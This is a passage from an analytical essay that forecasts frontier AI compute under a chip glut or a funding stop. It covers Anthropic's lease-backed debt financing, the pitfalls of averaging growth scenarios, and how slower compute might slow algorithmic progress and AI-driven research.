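| | Price the lab pays | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| | Lab's budget | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| | **Lab's compute** | **0.75** | **1.5** | **2.2** |

In 2027 the lab has the same compute in the glut as under scarcity but spends two-thirds as much, so its compute alone shows no break in the trend. Its compute in the two scenarios starts to differ a year later, when the orders that companies didn't place during the glut would have been arriving.

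Continued scarcity is a strong assumption, because it would require capital spending in 2029 to be 4.9 times its 2026 level. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is now nearly $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, so the 2029 level would require nearly 5%. A lab that now spends $40 billion a year, about Anthropic's rate, would spend roughly $490 billion. Epoch AI expects the leading labs to keep growing faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the industry's chips. After that, it thinks fourfold yearly growth would be possible only if AI were dramatically accelerating the whole economy.

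A funding stop would cut research compute by more than the table implies. If the lab uses 40% of its compute to serve paying customers and protects that work, a 25% fall in its total compute reduces the amount left for research from 60% to 35% of the original total, a cut of 42%.

### Would the money stop?

The labs' revenue makes a sudden 40% cut less likely than it would have been a year ago. According to Epoch AI (2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, so revenue roughly covers both bills before salaries and other costs. If investors withdrew but revenue held up, the labs might be able to keep the chips they have and stop adding more. A deep cut would probably require revenue to fall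 too, for example because many customers were start-ups that had lost their own funding. It could also happen if the labs' rents rose as steeply as their contracts imply while revenue stayed flat.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on lenders, in a case study of Anthropic. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt through companies' disclosures. Lenders arranged much of it early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so the case is a good test of whether investors will lend against growth that hasn't happened yet.

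About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A special-purpose company borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, has promised to cover part of any loss, up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it.

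| Class of debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No, and repaid last |

A2's interest rate is 2.75 percentage points lower than B's, which saves about $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth, since part of it may reflect that A2 lenders are also repaid first.

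The other $15.2 billion pays for building five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Despite that promise, investors wanted 7.75% interest to finance one of the sites, Lake Mariner. According to Epoch AI, construction delays and the limits on Google's support may explain the rate.

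Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its evidence supports this for 2026 and probably for 2027, when lenders will still be paying out money already committed. But the evidence covers only one company, whose revenue then rose fivefold. Only $4.5 billion of the nearly $50 billion, about 9%, had no supplier backing. In a general glut, Broadcom and Google would be losing chip sales and cloud revenue just as their guarantees fell due. NVIDIA would face the same problem with its guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, where it will also be the exclusive chip supplier and OpenAI the only tenant, according to The Signal (2026), a daily newsletter.

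Before Epoch AI's study, The Information had reached the opposite conclusion, that capital rather than computing was the main bottleneck in the build-out. It cited Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, and put the total investment at up to nearly $7 trillion. The two conclusions don't quite contradict each other, because Epoch AI was asking about the next year or two and The Information about the whole decade.

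According to Forkast, Blackstone was leading preliminary talks in early August on a second package for Anthropic, worth about $36 billion and structured like the first. But worldwide AI debt issuance dropped to $23 billion in September. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to use the structure for more than 20 gigawatts of systems by 2028. At the first deal's ratio, that could require about $690 billion, or two and a half years of all AI borrowing at September's pace. Lending would have to recover strongly for the plan to succeed.

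### One trend line for two futures

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a lab's compute triples every year, and a 30% chance that a funding stop holds its growth to 1.3-fold. After three years the lab has either

$$3^3 = 27 \quad\text{or}\quad 1.3^3 \approx 2.2$$

times the compute it started with. The average of the two growth rates is 2.49, and a trend line at that rate ends at 15 times. The average of the two outcomes is 19.6 times. Neither number is near anything the forecaster expects to happen.

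This can turn a sound belief into a wrong answer. Suppose the lab's largest run now takes 5×10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. Someone asks whether the lab will pass 10²⁸ within three years, a 20-fold increase. The trend line reaches only 7.7×10²⁷ by then, so a forecaster who relies on it would answer no, even though their own beliefs imply a 70% chance of yes.

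In the table, a glut with solvent labs would fall between the extremes, at about 7 times. Giving this case some probability fills part of the gap between them but doesn't move the most likely outcomes towards 15. It is better to state a forecast as separate cases with a probability for each.

A full fleet of GPUs should change the average outcome only slightly. By the earlier calculation, finding every chip busy lowers the chance of an overbuild from 30% to 27%. If every overbuild led to a funding stop, this would raise the average from 19.6 times to 20.3. Finding rents several times above break-even would lower the chance to 16% and raise the average to 23. These increases are upper limits, since some overbuilds would leave the labs solvent.

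### How much would slower compute slow AI?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a reason to think that training compute matters less than these forecasts imply. He was answering OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that labs set limits for themselves based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

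机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, reports Kaplan's view that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier below that level even without limiting the speed of its research.

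Those models used less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The fivefold yearly trend doesn't describe Anthropic, and it may not describe the other labs well either, since Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025.

At the price used earlier, 10²⁶ operations cost about $170 million, or roughly 0.4% of what Anthropic spends on compute a year. A lab could afford that even if funding stopped. On a flat budget, it could also make its largest run five times bigger each year for almost three years before the run took 40% of the money. The rest of the budget serves users and pays for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan gives this kind of work as the reason compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If he is right, a compute shortage would slow AI mainly by slowing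 the search for better algorithms.

The size of this effect depends on how closely algorithmic progress follows compute. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and better algorithms make each operation ten times as effective, so a developer's effective compute grows 30-fold, or 4.9 doublings. (The tenfold figure is invented, but it fits Kaplan's belief that algorithms contribute more than compute.) Now suppose growth in compute drops to 1.3-fold a year.

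| If algorithmic progress… | Gain from algorithms | Total gain | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| continues as before | 10-fold | 13-fold | 3.7 |
| slows by a third | 4.6-fold | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| slows as much as compute does | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.2 |

The same drop in compute slows overall progress by a quarter in the top row and by three-quarters in the bottom one. Algorithms have contributed most of the past gains, but we can't tell from this which row is right, because the labs made those gains while their compute was growing very fast.

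Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on the company's version of a broad capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. Something other than better pretraining produced the improvement. But reinforcement learning and the experiments behind it also need chips, so the improvement may still have taken a lot of compute.

Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If runs stopped growing, developers would miss the gains that appear only at larger scales. Davidson accepts this but thinks the slowdown is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress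 every few months, and their runs don't grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

Two things could limit how much a cut in compute slows AI progress. Researchers who lose compute can drop their least promising experiments first, so a 42% cut in research compute should reduce progress by less than 42%. AI systems also do more of the research themselves. AP (2026) reported in November that METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Some of that acceleration may have come from extra chips, since Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily separate the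 effect of AI doing research from the effect of more chips.

AI systems that do research also run on GPUs. In a glut, a solvent lab could run many more of them for the same money, which might offset much of the slower growth in training compute. If funding stopped, a lab would have to choose between running these systems and running their experiments. Hardware is quickly getting better at running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

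### How published timelines treat a slowdown

Forecasts that allow for slower compute growth mostly attribute it to limits on supply. In Epoch AI's lead-time model, a lab's compute grows more slowly because clusters take longer to build, even if the lab has the money. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow after a few years as labs run out of chips to take over from others. It does not expect AI progress to stop then, because even flat capital spending adds to the stock of chips for years and companies can keep training new models with the compute they have. The same reasoning applies to a mild glut, but a funding stop would be harsher because the labs' own budgets would shrink too.

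In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose deliberately slowing AI by having companies move chips away from research that makes models more capable. They estimate that capping such research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Their example company starts at 64%, so the cap would cut its compute for this research by about 77%.

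A market slump would reduce compute on a different schedule from the cap. After a funding stop, the invented lab has 75% less compute in 2027 than it would under continued scarcity, 83% less in 2028 and 92% less in 2029. That is about as severe as the cap in the first year and more severe later, so the delay could be longer than a year. In a glut with solvent labs, the shortfall is zero in 2027, 46% in 2028 and 73% in 2029. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research by the end of 2027 therefore has much more reason to worry about a funding stop than about a glut. For someone who expects it in the 2030s, the chips that companies don't order in 2028 could matter a great deal.
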